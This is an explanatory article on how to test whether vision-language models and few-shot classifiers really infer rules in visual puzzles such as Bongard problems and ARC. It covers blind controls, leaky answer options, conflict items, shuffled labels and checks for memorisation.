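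This choice of baseline also changes how to interpret a second control, in which Kołos and colleagues hid the images and kept the questions. Multiple-choice scores ranged from 4.4% to 29.1%. The highest score is more than 70 times the random baseline of 0.38%, which would suggest that the wording of the questions gives away a lot about the answers, but it is only slightly above a baseline of 25%.

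Models can score well without the question even when a test is sound. If a photograph shows a castle and the options are the names of four castles, the question is easy to guess, but answering it still requires recognising the castle. Kołos and colleagues had already used this control to improve their test. When models did too well on an item without its question, annotators reviewed the item and, for example, wrote more plausible wrong options. In a few-shot visual task, a high score without the support set would be more damaging, because a solver that can answer without it does not need to infer a rule.

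### Showing one image out of several

Some items require an image but not all of the images provided. *ASTERISM* examined 32,688 items from 19 public benchmarks and found that a single image was enough to answer 21.2% of them, and the question alone was enough for another 3.0%. For MaRVL, in which the solver checks a statement against a pair of images, the combined share was 55.8%.

The audit first removed 545 items that four models all answered correctly from one image in every rotation of the options. Two stronger models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then answered each remaining item with and without the images and named any single image that was sufficient. A person resolved their disagreements. Two reviewers also labelled a sample of 1,000 items. They agreed with each other on 82.3% of these items and with the audit on 82.6%, so the audit's percentages depend partly on judgement.

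This shows which items a solver could answer from one image. A second experiment tested how much 23 models gained from one image in practice. The researchers turned the hidden images grey but kept their number, order and size, so the layout of each item did not change. They then calculated a recovery ratio:

(accuracy with one image − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all images − accuracy with none)

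Suppose a model scores 30% with no images, 54% with one and 60% with all of them. All the images together add 30 points and one alone adds 24, so the ratio is 24/30, or 0.8. The score with no images is the right baseline because guessing and hints in the wording contribute to all three scores.

The median ratio was 0.78 on items the audit had removed because one image or the question alone was enough to answer them, and 0.18 on items it had kept. When the researchers used images from other items instead of grey squares, the medians were 0.65 and 0.14, so the difference does not depend on the grey squares.

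The ratio can understate the problem because the accuracy with one image is an average over all the images in the item. If only one of two images contains the answer, a model that reads it perfectly has a ratio of about 0.5. A median of 0.78 therefore suggests that, for many of the removed items, any one of several images is enough to answer.

The same control would work on a Bongard problem. A researcher could show the query with only one of the twelve drawings and its label. In Problem 7, a single tall figure is not enough to tell whether the rule concerns height, outline or something else. A model that still did well might be relying on how closely the query resembles that drawing. The baseline would be the model's score when shown only the query.

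### Showing only the answer options

Multiple-choice puzzles can leak the answer through the options. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle. The designer wants the seven wrong options to be tempting, so each differs from the right answer in just one attribute, either shape, size or colour. The middle column of the table lists the result.

| Option | One change to the right answer | All combinations of two values |
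|---|---|---|
| A | Large black triangle | Large black triangle |
| B | Large black square | Large black square |
| C | Large black circle | Large white triangle |
| D | Large black pentagon | Large white square |
| E | Medium black triangle | Small black triangle |
| F | Small black triangle | Small black square |
| G | Large white triangle | Small white triangle |
| H | Large grey triangle | Small white square |

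A solver can find the right answer in the middle column without seeing the puzzle. Five of the eight options are triangles, six are large and six are black. Choosing the most common value of each attribute gives a large black triangle. A solver that does this scores 100% on such puzzles, while random guessing would score 12.5%.

The method does not depend on these particular shapes and colours. If *a* of the wrong options change the shape, the right shape appears 8 − *a* times. Every other shape appears only once, because two options that differ from the right answer only in shape would be identical if they had the same shape. The right shape is therefore the most common unless all seven wrong options change the shape, in which case all eight shapes appear once and the options don't reveal the right answer.

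The right-hand column removes the cue. It uses two values for each attribute and includes all eight combinations, so half of the options are triangles, half are large and half are black. Each pair of values, such as "large" and "black", also appears equally often. Counting values no longer helps, so a solver that sees only the options should score 12.5%. The design also makes partial knowledge easier to recognise. A solver that works out only the shape has four options left and scores 25%, and one that works out the shape and the size scores 50%.

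Other cues could remain. If the right answer were black in 80% of the puzzles, a solver could learn to prefer black, so the designer also has to make each colour the right answer equally often. An options-only run would reveal such a preference if the model had learned it.

RAVEN's matrix puzzles had biased options too. According to Małkiński and Mańdziuk, RAVEN and its two successors, I-RAVEN and RAVEN-FAIR, differ only in how they generate the options. CoPINet's much lower score on I-RAVEN must therefore come from the new options. CoPINet may not have used the matrices in RAVEN, or the new wrong options may be harder to rule out. Running CoPINet on RAVEN's options alone would help to distinguish these explanations.

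### What a blind score leaves open

A model that can answer an item without the images may still use them when it has them. If it sees the muddy channel, it might infer a flood from the debris or rely on the words "rescue workers", and its answer would be the same. The blind result shows that the question is a poor test of vision, but not how the model answered it with the images.

Wrong answers can provide better evidence of what a model does when it has all the images. For items that require more than one image, *ASTERISM* compared each model's wrong answers with the answers it had given from single images. For three models, 75% to 85% of the wrong answers repeated one of these single-image answers, while a wrong option chosen at random would have matched about half the time. This suggests that the models often relied on one image even when they had all of them. But a model that misreads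 a photograph on its own may misread it in the same way alongside others, so some of the matches could be errors of perception.

Subtracting the blind score from the ordinary score does not measure understanding. Suppose a model infers the rule in 60% of yes-no items and guesses on the rest. It scores 80% with the examples and 50% without them, and the difference of 30 points is half the true figure. Dividing that difference by the 50 points available above chance gives 60%, but a model that used line thickness in 60% of the items and guessed on the rest would get the same scores.

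Subtracting accuracy without images from accuracy with images can give a misleading measure of understanding. Gemma4-31B scored 78% on the block-counting task with images and 100% without them, which would put its understanding at minus 22 points. On the multiple-choice items of Kołos and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored almost the same with images, at 61.3% and 62.5%. Without images, Claude fell to 4.4% and GPT-5.4 to 24.0%. Claude may have fallen further because it declined to answer more often, or changed its answer more often when the options moved, so its larger drop does not show that it understands images better.

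A model can answer a question correctly without images and incorrectly with them. Guo and colleagues give the example of a question about which side of a player a puck passed on. GPT-6 Astra got it right on its first attempt without the media but wrong on all three attempts with the media. Comparing the two runs item by item is therefore more informative than subtracting one total from the other.

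A blind score at chance is reassuring only if the test is large enough. Bongard-OpenWorld's full test set has 400 queries. If the labels are balanced, random guessing averages 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A cue that revealed 5% of the answers would raise the expected blind score to 52.5%, only one standard deviation above chance, so a single blind run would usually fail to detect it.

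A blind test, however large, covers only the information that remains once the images are removed. The drop in scores supports the conclusion that the models needed something in the images, which is narrower than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that their benchmark measures genuine visual reasoning. The models could have recognised a memorised puzzle by its drawings, which they can't do when the drawings are hidden. They could also have used a cue within the images. In the enlarged version of Problem 7, a model that goes by line thickness would fall to 50% without the drawings, just like a model that compares height with width.

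## Tests in which the rule and the cue give different answers

In Problem 7, conflict items such as tall figures with thin lines can distinguish a model that compares height with width from one that relies on line thickness, which a blind control cannot do.

### How to build a conflict item

To test whether a solver relies on a suspected cue, a researcher keeps the rule fixed and changes how the cue relates to the label. For example, in a photographic Bongard problem whose rule is "riding a bicycle", the six positive photographs might show people riding on a street, and the six negative ones people repairing bicycles in a garage. The researcher then adds two queries, one showing a person riding through a garage and the other a person repairing a bicycle on a street. A solver that uses the rule gets both right, one that goes by the background gets both wrong, and one that always gives the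 same answer gets one right.

In this support set, "on a street" fits all twelve photographs as well as "riding a bicycle" does, so a solver that goes by the background has found an unintended rule that the examples don't contradict. Its wrong answers show which rule it tends to use, but not whether it could find the intended one. Moving some of the support photographs to the other background changes what the test measures, because the examples then contradict the background rule.

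| Support set | Photographs the background sorts correctly | What wrong answers to the two queries suggest |
|---|---|---|
| All riders on a street, all repairs in a garage | 12 of 12 | The solver prefers the background when both rules fit |
| One rider in a garage, one repair on a street | 10 of 12 | The solver follows the background despite two counterexamples |
| Half of each group in each place | 6 of 12 | The solver cannot find the rule, or links riding with streets from its training |

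The version with two counterexamples is the fairest test for a shortcut, since only the intended rule fits all twelve photographs but the background still fits most of them. The balanced version is a useful control because a solver that fails it may be unable to recognise riding.

Conflict items can also arise by accident, as in the ConceptARC puzzle that Gemini 2.5 Pro got wrong by ranking the objects by size.

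### A benchmark for few-shot image classifiers

*Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, European Conference on Computer Vision, 2024) presented an early systematic version of these tests. In each task, a classifier is given one or five labelled photographs from each of five categories and sorts new photographs into those categories. A captioning model describes every photograph, and a program collects the nouns and adjectives from the descriptions as possible cues.

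The program gives each category a cue at random. All of the category's support photographs have that cue and none of the other four categories' cues. The query photographs lack their own category's cue and, where possible, have another category's. If the support set contains blue vases and green bowls, for example, a green vase makes a good query, because a classifier that relies on colour will label it a bowl.

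Zheng and colleagues tested ten classifiers on three photograph collections and recorded each classifier's accuracy on its worst category in each task. With five examples per category, this accuracy averaged 43.9% across the classifiers on randomly drawn miniImageNet tasks and 28.8% on the constructed ones. The average drop was 26 percentage points on tieredImageNet and 15 on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs.

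With one example per category, the drop on miniImageNet was 7 points. Zheng and colleagues conclude that more examples demonstrate a cue more strongly. But the classifiers lost about a third of their accuracy in both cases, so the larger drop may only reflect a higher starting accuracy. The BOIL classifier lost only 2 points with five examples, but it started at 15%, so it had little accuracy to lose.

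Reversing the cue lowered accuracy much more than removing it. On miniImageNet, the average drop was 5 points when the query photographs only lacked their own category's cue, and 13 points when they also had another category's cue. The full method also avoids queries with other common attributes, which raised the drop to 15 points.

Those last 2 points may have another cause, since photographs without common attributes may be unusual examples of their category and so harder to recognise. The captions are also unreliable. When the researchers checked one captioning model's output against another's on the bird photographs, agreement was 59% or 70%, depending on which model served as the reference. But the ranking of the ten classifiers hardly changed with the captioning model, so the comparison between classifiers is more trustworthy than the individual cues.

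### Conflict tests for vision-language models

Later tests cover vision-language models, general-purpose systems that take both images and text. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked eleven of them which of two objects was closer to the camera. Nearer objects tend to look larger and appear lower in a photograph. The researchers rendered scenes in which these cues agreed with the true depth, contradicted it or were unrelated to it.

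LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B scored 98.6% when both cues were right and 7.4% when vertical position was misleading. Guessing would score 50%, so the model nearly always followed vertical position. Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 94.4% to 42.8%, which is harder to interpret because it could result from guessing or from following vertical position on about half of the items. The gaps were smaller in real photographs, where LLaVA-OneVision fell from 86.2% to 46.5% and Qwen from 89.2% to 75.0%.

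A model may fail a conflict item even when it has the necessary information. Zou and Marttinen could read the correct order from Qwen's internal representations 99.0% of the time on the rendered scenes with misleading vertical positions.

In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly and looked for errors that a misleading cue could explain, such as calling sunny weather rainy because someone holds an umbrella. For each cue, they generated ten images with it and ten without it. They kept the 124 cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

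OpenAI's o3 scored 50.0% on the generated images with a cue and 85.5% on ordinary questions. This gap does not measure how often cues mislead o3 in everyday use, because Yang and colleagues selected cues that mislead models. The two scores also come from different questions, and the ordinary ones may have been easier. A 30-point drop is only three images out of ten, so some of the 124 cues may have passed the filter by chance.

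The tests in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) are closer to few-shot tasks. The researchers edited images to contradict what models have learned about the world, for instance by giving a peacock three legs. Without examples, models often answered that it had two. They then put sixteen solved examples in the prompt, mixing ordinary and edited images and balancing the answers. Qwen3-VL 235B's accuracy rose by 27.2 points on edited images and 2.9 points on ordinary ones.

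With the examples, the smaller Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting the legs of edited animals rose from 4.2% to 35.8%. The model must have used the images. If it had only learned to avoid the usual number, it would have got nearly all the ordinary animals wrong, but its accuracy on those fell by only 7 points. A failure on a conflict item can therefore depend on the support set as well as on the model.

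Scores on ordinary items can be very poor predictors of scores on conflict items. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (Mohammad and Younis, 2026) tested 18 models on whether an object was in a photograph. It ranked them once by their errors on random objects and once by how often they reported absent objects that the scene suggested. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.15.

The overall score on a mixed test therefore depends on its share of conflict items. If that share is *d*, the total error is:

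(1 − *d*) × error on ordinary items + *d* × error on conflict items

Suppose model A gets 5% of ordinary items and 65% of conflict items wrong, and model B gets 15% and 35% wrong. Both have a total error of 20% when a quarter of the items are conflict items. A has the lower total error when the share of conflict items is smaller, and B does when it is larger. Researchers should therefore report error rates for the two kinds of item separately.

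### High accuracy without a stated rule

The Bongard classifiers of Raghuraman and colleagues show why this matters for few-shot visual tasks, because they sort images without producing an explicit rule. An image encoder turns each photograph or drawing into a list of numbers called features, and a simple classifier compares the query's features with those of the support set. One version picks the side whose average is closer, another picks the side most common among the nearest support images, and a third, a support vector machine (SVM), fits a boundary between the two sides.

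The researchers' main change was to standardise each feature within each problem:

standardised value = (value − mean of the support images) / their standard deviation

A small example shows why this can help. Suppose brightness is unrelated to the rule and has a standard deviation of 1, but happens to average 10.2 on the positive side and 9.8 on the negative side. A second feature, which tracks the rule, is 0.6 in every positive image and 0.4 in every negative one, so its standard deviation is 0.1. A positive query has a brightness of 9.5 and a second feature of 0.6.

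Before standardising, the test example's squared distance is 0.7² + 0² = 0.49 from the positive average and 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 from the negative one, so the classifier wrongly calls it negative. Standardising multiplies differences in the second feature by ten, so the squared distances become 0.49 and 0.3² + 2² = 4.09, and the classifier correctly calls it positive.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the score before standardising on the left of each arrow. Guessing would score 50%.

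| Method | Bongard-LOGO | Bongard-HOI | Bongard's original problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest average | 67.1 → 73.0 | 68.9 → 71.1 | 57.5 → 57.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 64.4 → 74.2 | 63.4 → 69.4 | 56.8 → 58.1 |
| SVM | 69.2 → 74.0 | 69.6 → 71.0 | 60.1 → 61.3 |
| Trained Transformer | 75.3 | 72.5 | 60.8 |
| Trained Transformer and adapted encoder | – | 76.4 | – |

For their best results, Raghuraman and colleagues went beyond standardising and trained a Transformer, a type of neural network, to predict the boundary that an SVM would draw with more complete information. To reach the 76.4% on Bongard-HOI, they also trained the image encoder further, which on its own gave 74.4%. People scored 91.4%.

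On a favourable reading, standardising lets a classifier use the contrast between examples. If every photograph in a problem contains a laptop, the laptop is irrelevant to the rule, and subtracting the mean removes it. This makes sense for Bongard-HOI, whose negatives show the same object as its positives. The nearest-neighbour results support this reading. Standardising with statistics from the problem itself raised accuracy on Bongard-HOI to 69.4%, while using statistics from the whole training set raised it only to 65.9%.

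For the SVM, standardising with training-set statistics worked just as well (71.2% against 71.0%), so the gain did not depend on comparing the examples in a problem. The mean and standard deviation are also computed without the labels, so standardising does not distinguish a feature that follows the rule from one that follows a cue. If the second feature in the example above recorded whether the scene was a street, standardising would strengthen the background cue in the same way.

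Sorting the support set correctly also does not show that an SVM has found a rule. Each Bongard-HOI photograph has 1,024 features, so a boundary can almost always separate twelve images, even if they are labelled at random.

The results show that information about the whole problem can improve a classifier, but not whether the classifier responds to the action or to something that accompanies it. The bicycle queries would help to answer this, because a classifier that relied on the background should do worse on them after standardising, even though its ordinary score had risen.

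### Near misses

A near miss is a wrong answer that breaks exactly one constraint. *TACIT Benchmark* (Medeiros, 2026) uses four near misses as the wrong options in each multiple-choice puzzle. In a maze, one wrong path crosses a wall, one has a gap, one changes layers without a portal, and one ends at the wrong exit. A model that accepts any path from start to finish may choose the one that crosses a wall, so its mistake shows which constraint it ignored.

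Near misses prevent a model from choosing by overall resemblance, but the options can still reveal the answer, as with the large black triangle in the earlier example. In TACIT's matrix puzzles, if each of the four wrong tiles changes a different attribute (shape, colour, rotation or number of figures), the right tile has the most common value of every attribute. TACIT also has a version in which models must draw the answer, which avoids this problem.

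Yes-no queries also avoid it if the solver sees them one at a time. For Problem 7, a researcher could use two rectangles with equally thick lines, one slightly taller than it is wide and the other slightly wider than it is tall. A solver that relied on line thickness could not tell them apart, but one with the right rule might also fail if the difference between height and width were too small for it to see. Varying the proportions would show where the solver's accuracy begins to fall.

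### Shuffled support labels

Shuffling the support labels tests whether a solver uses them. The images and the format stay the same, but the labels no longer indicate the rule. If a solver still classifies the queries correctly, it must be relying on something else, such as a memorised solution or a cue in the query.

Wang and colleagues tried this with 32 examples of simple visual tasks, such as naming the colour of a shape. Qwen3-VL 235B scored 81.1% with no examples and 57.5% with examples whose answers were wrongly matched, so the false answers influenced it. The much smaller 2B version scored 63.7% and 63.4%, which suggests that they had little effect on it.

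The labels in a Bongard problem need more careful shuffling because there are so few images. There are 924 ways to divide twelve drawings into two groups of six, and in 262 of them (28%), at least four drawings on each side keep their original label. A solver could still recover the rule from that majority, which would be a strength. Raghuraman and colleagues flipped some labels in training on Bongard-HOI to make their Transformer more robust to errors. Swapping exactly three labels on each side removes the majority. Swapping all twelve is also informative, because a solver that follows the labels should reverse its answers.

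A solver can depend on the labels without using the intended rule. In the bicycle problem, a solver that relies on the background also needs the labels to learn which side has the streets, so shuffling them would disrupt it too.

Researchers can also change the example images and keep their labels. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) reports that blacking out the example images made little difference to most of the models tested, which suggests that those models relied mainly on the accompanying text. Wang and colleagues found the opposite for Qwen3-VL 32B. Its leg-counting score fell from 54.4% with the full examples to 28.4% with blank images, below the 32.1% it scored with no examples.

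In *Mimicking or Reasoning*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) took the examples from a different dataset than the query. Performance often fell as they added examples, and models tended to copy the answers in the examples. How models use examples therefore varies between models and tasks, and needs checking each time.

### Unsuspected cues and unfamiliar images

A conflict test covers only the cues that its designer thought of. Suppose all the riders in the bicycle problem wear helmets, including the one in the garage, and nobody repairing a bicycle does. A solver that looks for helmets would get both queries right. A model that resists one cue also may not resist another. Mohammad and Younis measured how much models relied on misleading text and on misleading scenes, and found no clear relationship between the two (correlation −0.34, 95% confidence interval −0.76 to 0.20).

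Starting from errors, as Yang and colleagues did, can reveal cues that nobody suspected, but it misses cues that have so far led only to right answers. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a program for rules written in formal logic, which counts the ways to get every label right while misreading the images. Suppose the rule is that one of two handwritten digits is a 1 and the other is a 0. A model that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets every label right, so no conflict item within that task could expose it. Few rules about photographs are precise enough for such a program.

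Editing an image to create a conflict can make it strange in other ways. Two annotators checked the edited images of Wang and colleagues and accepted only 510 of 936 overall and 36% of the leg-counting images. The researchers also used the same image generator for the ordinary images, so that both sets would carry any traces it leaves. But a three-legged peacock is still unusual, and a model may fail on it because it expects two legs or because it handles unfamiliar animals badly.

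Mohammad and Younis erase an object from a photograph, leave the surroundings that suggest it, and ask whether it is there. As a matched control, they ask about an unrelated absent object in the same edited photograph and subtract the errors on that question, which largely cancels out any general difficulty the models have with edited images. They also tested two models with placebo edits, which changed the answers only about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

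Unedited photographs avoid these problems, but the researcher cannot control what else differs between them. For Bongard problems, the simplest remedy is to choose cues that look ordinary at every value. A tall rectangle with thin lines is as ordinary as one with thick lines, and people sometimes ride bicycles through garages. Grid puzzles allow exact edits, but a grid with changed symbols may also be unfamiliar.

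## Tests for memorised tasks and familiar formats

Blind controls and conflict items built around a visual cue can both miss memorisation. To detect it, a researcher has to change whatever the model may have memorised while keeping the puzzle about as difficult.

### Answers, rules and habits

A model may have memorised the answer to a particular task. For the ConceptARC puzzle with the grey dividing line, that answer is the output grid for the published query. A researcher can test for this memorisation by writing a new query that uses the same rule but has a different answer. If the new query differs from the published query in many cells and the model still gives the published query's output grid, it has almost certainly seen that grid before.

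A model that has memorised the rule instead of the answer will solve the new query. To detect this, researchers need examples that look familiar but follow a different rule. Suppose a researcher edits the puzzle's example outputs to keep the right half, instead of the left, when the halves differ. A solver that follows the examples will now output the right half, while one that relies on the remembered rule will output the left. This is a conflict item with the remembered rule in place of the cue.

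A model may also have learned habits from many similar puzzles, such as treating 0 as the empty background of a grid, without memorising any particular task. It still needs the examples to choose among familiar rules, but the habits make that choice easier by leaving fewer rules to consider. If a solver considers 100 unrelated features instead of 10,000, the number expected to separate a Bongard problem's twelve drawings correctly by chance falls from about five to 0.05, so a feature that fits is much more likely to be the intended one. The habits help only when the puzzle's rule is among the familiar ones.

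| What the model has stored | Change that should lower its score | Change that may leave its score the same |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to a task | A new query for the same rule | A different wording of the instructions |
| The rule of a known task | Familiar-looking examples with a different rule | A new query for the same rule |
| Habits from many similar puzzles | An unfamiliar format or an unfamiliar kind of rule | New puzzles of the same kind |

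### Gemini 3 and ARC's colour code

The text version of ARC's grids represents each colour with an arbitrary digit from 0 to 9. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think during a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC benchmarks. The model wrote "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." Green and magenta are ARC's colours for 3 and 6, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

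A lucky guess is unlikely, since even a model that knew ARC's ten colours and assigned them to digits at random would get both of these right only once in 90 attempts. The code also doesn't follow a common convention. In the standard codes for coloured text on computer terminals, for example, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. Gemini must therefore have learned the code in training, and Chollet and colleagues conclude that its training data contained a lot of ARC material.

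A model can know ARC's colour code without knowing the answers to its puzzles. The Foundation publishes hundreds of training tasks so that solvers can learn the format, and the colours appear in public software that displays the puzzles. Knowing that a 3 is green also does not reveal a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues believe that familiarity with ARC raises models' scores, but they cannot measure by how much or tell whether developers caused this familiarity on purpose. They quote one passage from one model and do not report how often such passages occur.

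### Practice on generated puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation guards against memorisation mainly by keeping test tasks secret. ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles than ARC-AGI-1 in the same format, includes 120 "semi-private" and 120 private test tasks. The Foundation tests commercial models on the semi-private tasks through the developers' servers, so these tasks could leak. It keeps the private tasks for competition entries, and in theory these do not leak.

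Keeping the test puzzles secret prevents a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on very similar puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on its newest benchmark, describes how this could happen. A developer has a model invent puzzles like the public ones and solve them, checks the solutions automatically, and trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct ones. Repeating the cycle could produce millions of puzzles. If the Foundation made its private puzzles in the same way as its public ones, almost every private puzzle would resemble one that the model had practised, leaving it little to work out during the test.

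This could work when there are few possible rules. As a simplified example, suppose each rule is a sequence of operations from a list of 50, such as "mirror the grid" or "fill the largest shape". There are 2,500 possible two-step rules, so a million randomly generated puzzles would include about 400 for each rule. There are 125,000 three-step rules, which would have about eight puzzles each. There are 6.25 million four-step rules, and about 85% of them would never appear among the million puzzles.

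Practice should therefore help most on tests with short rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 82 approaches, reports that most ARC-AGI-1 tasks require only one or two steps and that ARC-AGI-2 was meant to require more. But the example may understate the effect of practice, because a model that has mastered every two-step rule may be able to chain two of them.

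The Foundation believes that this kind of practice has already affected scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Its paper cites the colour code as evidence, but the code only shows that Gemini had seen ARC material, not that anyone had trained it on generated puzzles. The evidence is more direct for competition teams because they publish their methods. NVARC, which won the 2025 competition, used generated puzzles heavily but scored only 24% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Such practice therefore does not guarantee a high score, at least for the small models that the competition allowed.

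A network can solve some ARC puzzles without having memorised any others. Chollet and colleagues describe CompressARC, a tiny network that starts from random settings for each puzzle and trains on that puzzle alone. It solved 20% of ARC-AGI-1's evaluation tasks and 4% of ARC-AGI-2's. Its designers could still build in some of their knowledge of what ARC puzzles look like.

Whether practice makes a score misleading depends on what the score is meant to measure. Chollet designed ARC to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, and a model that has practised nearly every type of puzzle has few new skills to learn. Practice is less of a problem for someone who only wants to know whether a model infers rules from examples, because a practised model still has to infer them. To test for learning beyond what a model has practised, *ARC-AGI-3* recommends making private tasks systematically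 different from public ones.

### Replacing the digits with symbols

If a model depends on ARC's usual format, changing the format should lower its score. Beger and colleagues tested this by replacing each digit with a symbol. For example, 0 became "!", 1 became "?" and 4 became "#". They kept the prompt the same and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on the public evaluation tasks of both benchmarks. The table gives its accuracy in per cent and the drop in percentage points.

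| Benchmark and run | Digits | Symbols | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2 | 63.2 | 14.0 |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8 | 67.1 | 13.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5 | 16.8 | 5.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5 | 13.5 | 10.0 |

Two runs with the same format differed by at most 3.9 points, so random variation probably does not explain the drop on ARC-AGI-1. The drop on ARC-AGI-2 is smaller in points and less consistent. GPT-5.2 still solved about 65% of the ARC-AGI-1 tasks when symbols replaced the digits, so most of its success did not depend on seeing digits.

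Beger and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.2 has adapted too closely to the digits through training on ARC tasks. They say it may also use numerical shortcuts, such as ranking colours by their number, which are much harder to use with symbols. They call the experiment preliminary.

A rival explanation is that symbols are harder than digits for a language model to process. Such models read text in chunks called tokens, and they may split a row of symbols into less convenient chunks than a row of digits. Several of the symbols also have other uses in computer code, where a hash sign often begins a comment. These difficulties would lower the score of even a model that had never seen an ARC puzzle. GPT-5.2 lost about a third of its accuracy on ARC-AGI-2 and less than a fifth on ARC-AGI-1, which fits both explanations. A slightly higher risk of misreading at each step would lower accuracy more on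 longer puzzles, and losing the familiar format might do the same.

The model may also have memorised some of the answers, because both evaluation sets are public. Symbols could have made those tasks harder to recognise. A rerun on the semi-private tasks would help to test for memorisation, since a model is much less likely to have seen their answers.

A researcher can measure how much harder symbols are to process than digits by telling the model the rule and asking it only to apply it, once in each format. If the model does equally well in both, the symbols are not hard to read or write. If it does worse with symbols, the researcher could repeat the comparison on grids unrelated to ARC, such as seating plans. A similar drop there would point to a general difficulty with symbols rather than one that comes from practice on ARC.

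Another useful control would be to keep the digits 0 to 9 but change which colour each one represents, so that every 3 might become a 7 and every 7 a 4. The grids would contain the same characters as before, so GPT-5.2's score should not fall if its only problem was processing symbols. A fall would suggest that the model relies on ARC's usual assignment of digits to colours. Comparing a version in which 0 still marks the background with one in which it does not would show how much of the fall comes from that one convention.

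If the score stayed the same, several explanations would remain. The symbols might be hard to process, or the model's training data might have included digit grids with reshuffled colours, since reshuffling is an easy way to turn one puzzle into many. Numerical shortcuts could also still work, because ARC's digits were already arbitrary. A reshuffle should remove some accidental numerical patterns and create about as many new ones, leaving the average score unchanged.

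Numerical shortcuts would still show up in individual answers. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule of breaking ties by colour number could give a different output after the colour numbers are reshuffled. A researcher could run each puzzle under several reshuffles, translate the outputs back into the original colours and count how often they agree. If a solver's rule does not depend on the numbers, the outputs should match, apart from the random variation that also occurs when the puzzle is rerun unchanged.

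### Swapping the sides of a Bongard problem

In *Bongards at the Boundary of Perception and Reasoning*, Langenfeld and colleagues swapped the two sides of Bongard problems because they suspected that models might have memorised the hundred original problems. They gave the model the correct rule and five labelled drawings from each side, and had it classify the remaining drawing from each side. They repeated this six times per problem, leaving out each drawing once.

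Langenfeld and colleagues then swapped the sides and changed the rule to match, so that the wide figures in Problem 7 became the positive examples. GPT-4o's accuracy went from 77.5% to 77.1%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 83.5% to 83.8%. They conclude that memorisation does not fully explain the models' performance.

The result is evidence against one kind of memorisation. If a model had stored which side each drawing belongs to and ignored the labels in the prompt, it would get every memorised drawing wrong after the swap. A model that answered a tenth of the drawings this way would lose ten percentage points of accuracy, but neither model lost more than 0.4.

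But the test provides almost no evidence about whether the models remembered rules, because the prompt already contained the rule and they had no need to remember it. Even without the rule in the prompt, a model that recalled "taller than wide or wider than tall" could use it just as well after the swap by checking the labels to see which side was which.

Memorisation could matter more in their other task, in which the model is given all twelve drawings and must state the rule. GPT-4o solved 24 of 99 problems and Claude 44, while people solved 47 on average. A larger system, which generated several candidate rules and checked them against the drawings, raised the models' scores to 31 and 51. For half of the candidates, Langenfeld and colleagues included the solutions to the three preceding problems in the prompt as examples. A model that had memorised the published list of solutions could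 continue the list without using the drawings.

Giving a model the solutions to the three preceding problems makes sense, because Bongard arranged his problems so that later ones build on earlier ones. But those solutions might also help the model recall the list of solutions from memory. To test this, a researcher could give the model the same three solutions without any drawings and ask it for the next one. A model that often succeeded would have to know the list, because the preceding solutions alone rarely determine the next.

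### Newly written tasks

A model cannot have memorised the answers to puzzles written after its training ended. If it does much worse on new puzzles than on old ones, it may have memorised some of the old ones, but the new ones may also be harder. Vahdati and colleagues found that systems of every type scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1. That is weak evidence of memorisation, because ARC-AGI-2 is harder for people too. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 300 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-2 task and about 30 seconds to solve an ARC-AGI-1 task. Difficulty can vary even within one benchmark. Beger and colleagues describe ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set as somewhat easier than its private one.

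Human scores give a rough correction for any difference in difficulty between the old and new puzzles. Suppose a model's accuracy falls from 90% on the old puzzles to 70% on the new ones, while people's falls from 85% to 75%. Subtracting the human drop of 10 points from the model's drop of 20 leaves 10 points that memorisation might explain. This assumes that the same changes make a puzzle harder for people and for models. But a larger grid may be barely harder for a person, while a language model may have to write hundreds more digits without a mistake.

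Random assignment makes this assumption unnecessary. A designer could write 400 puzzles, publish 200 of them chosen at random, and keep the rest secret. The two halves would differ in difficulty only by chance, so a model that later did much better on the published half would probably have benefited from its publication. With 200 puzzles in each half and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error of the difference is four percentage points, so the test would reliably detect only fairly large effects.

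Randomly assigning puzzles to two halves makes the halves as similar as possible, so comparing a model's scores on them cannot reveal habits it learned by practising that kind of puzzle. A model that has practised on a million generated puzzles of the same kind would do equally well on both halves. Puzzles of a different kind could reveal these habits, but their difficulty would be hard to match to that of the originals. To detect both memorised answers and habits, a designer therefore needs two new sets, one that closely matches the old puzzles and one that differs from them.

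Judging whether a puzzle is really different is also difficult. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small games, and its designers compared them by the length of the programs that solve them. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. Suppose each game has a 200-line solution. The designers would reject the pair if one program of 200 lines or fewer solved both. If the two solutions shared 120 lines, a combined program would need about 280 lines, only 30% shorter, and the pair would pass. The test therefore rejects near-copies but allows games to share many of their mechanics.

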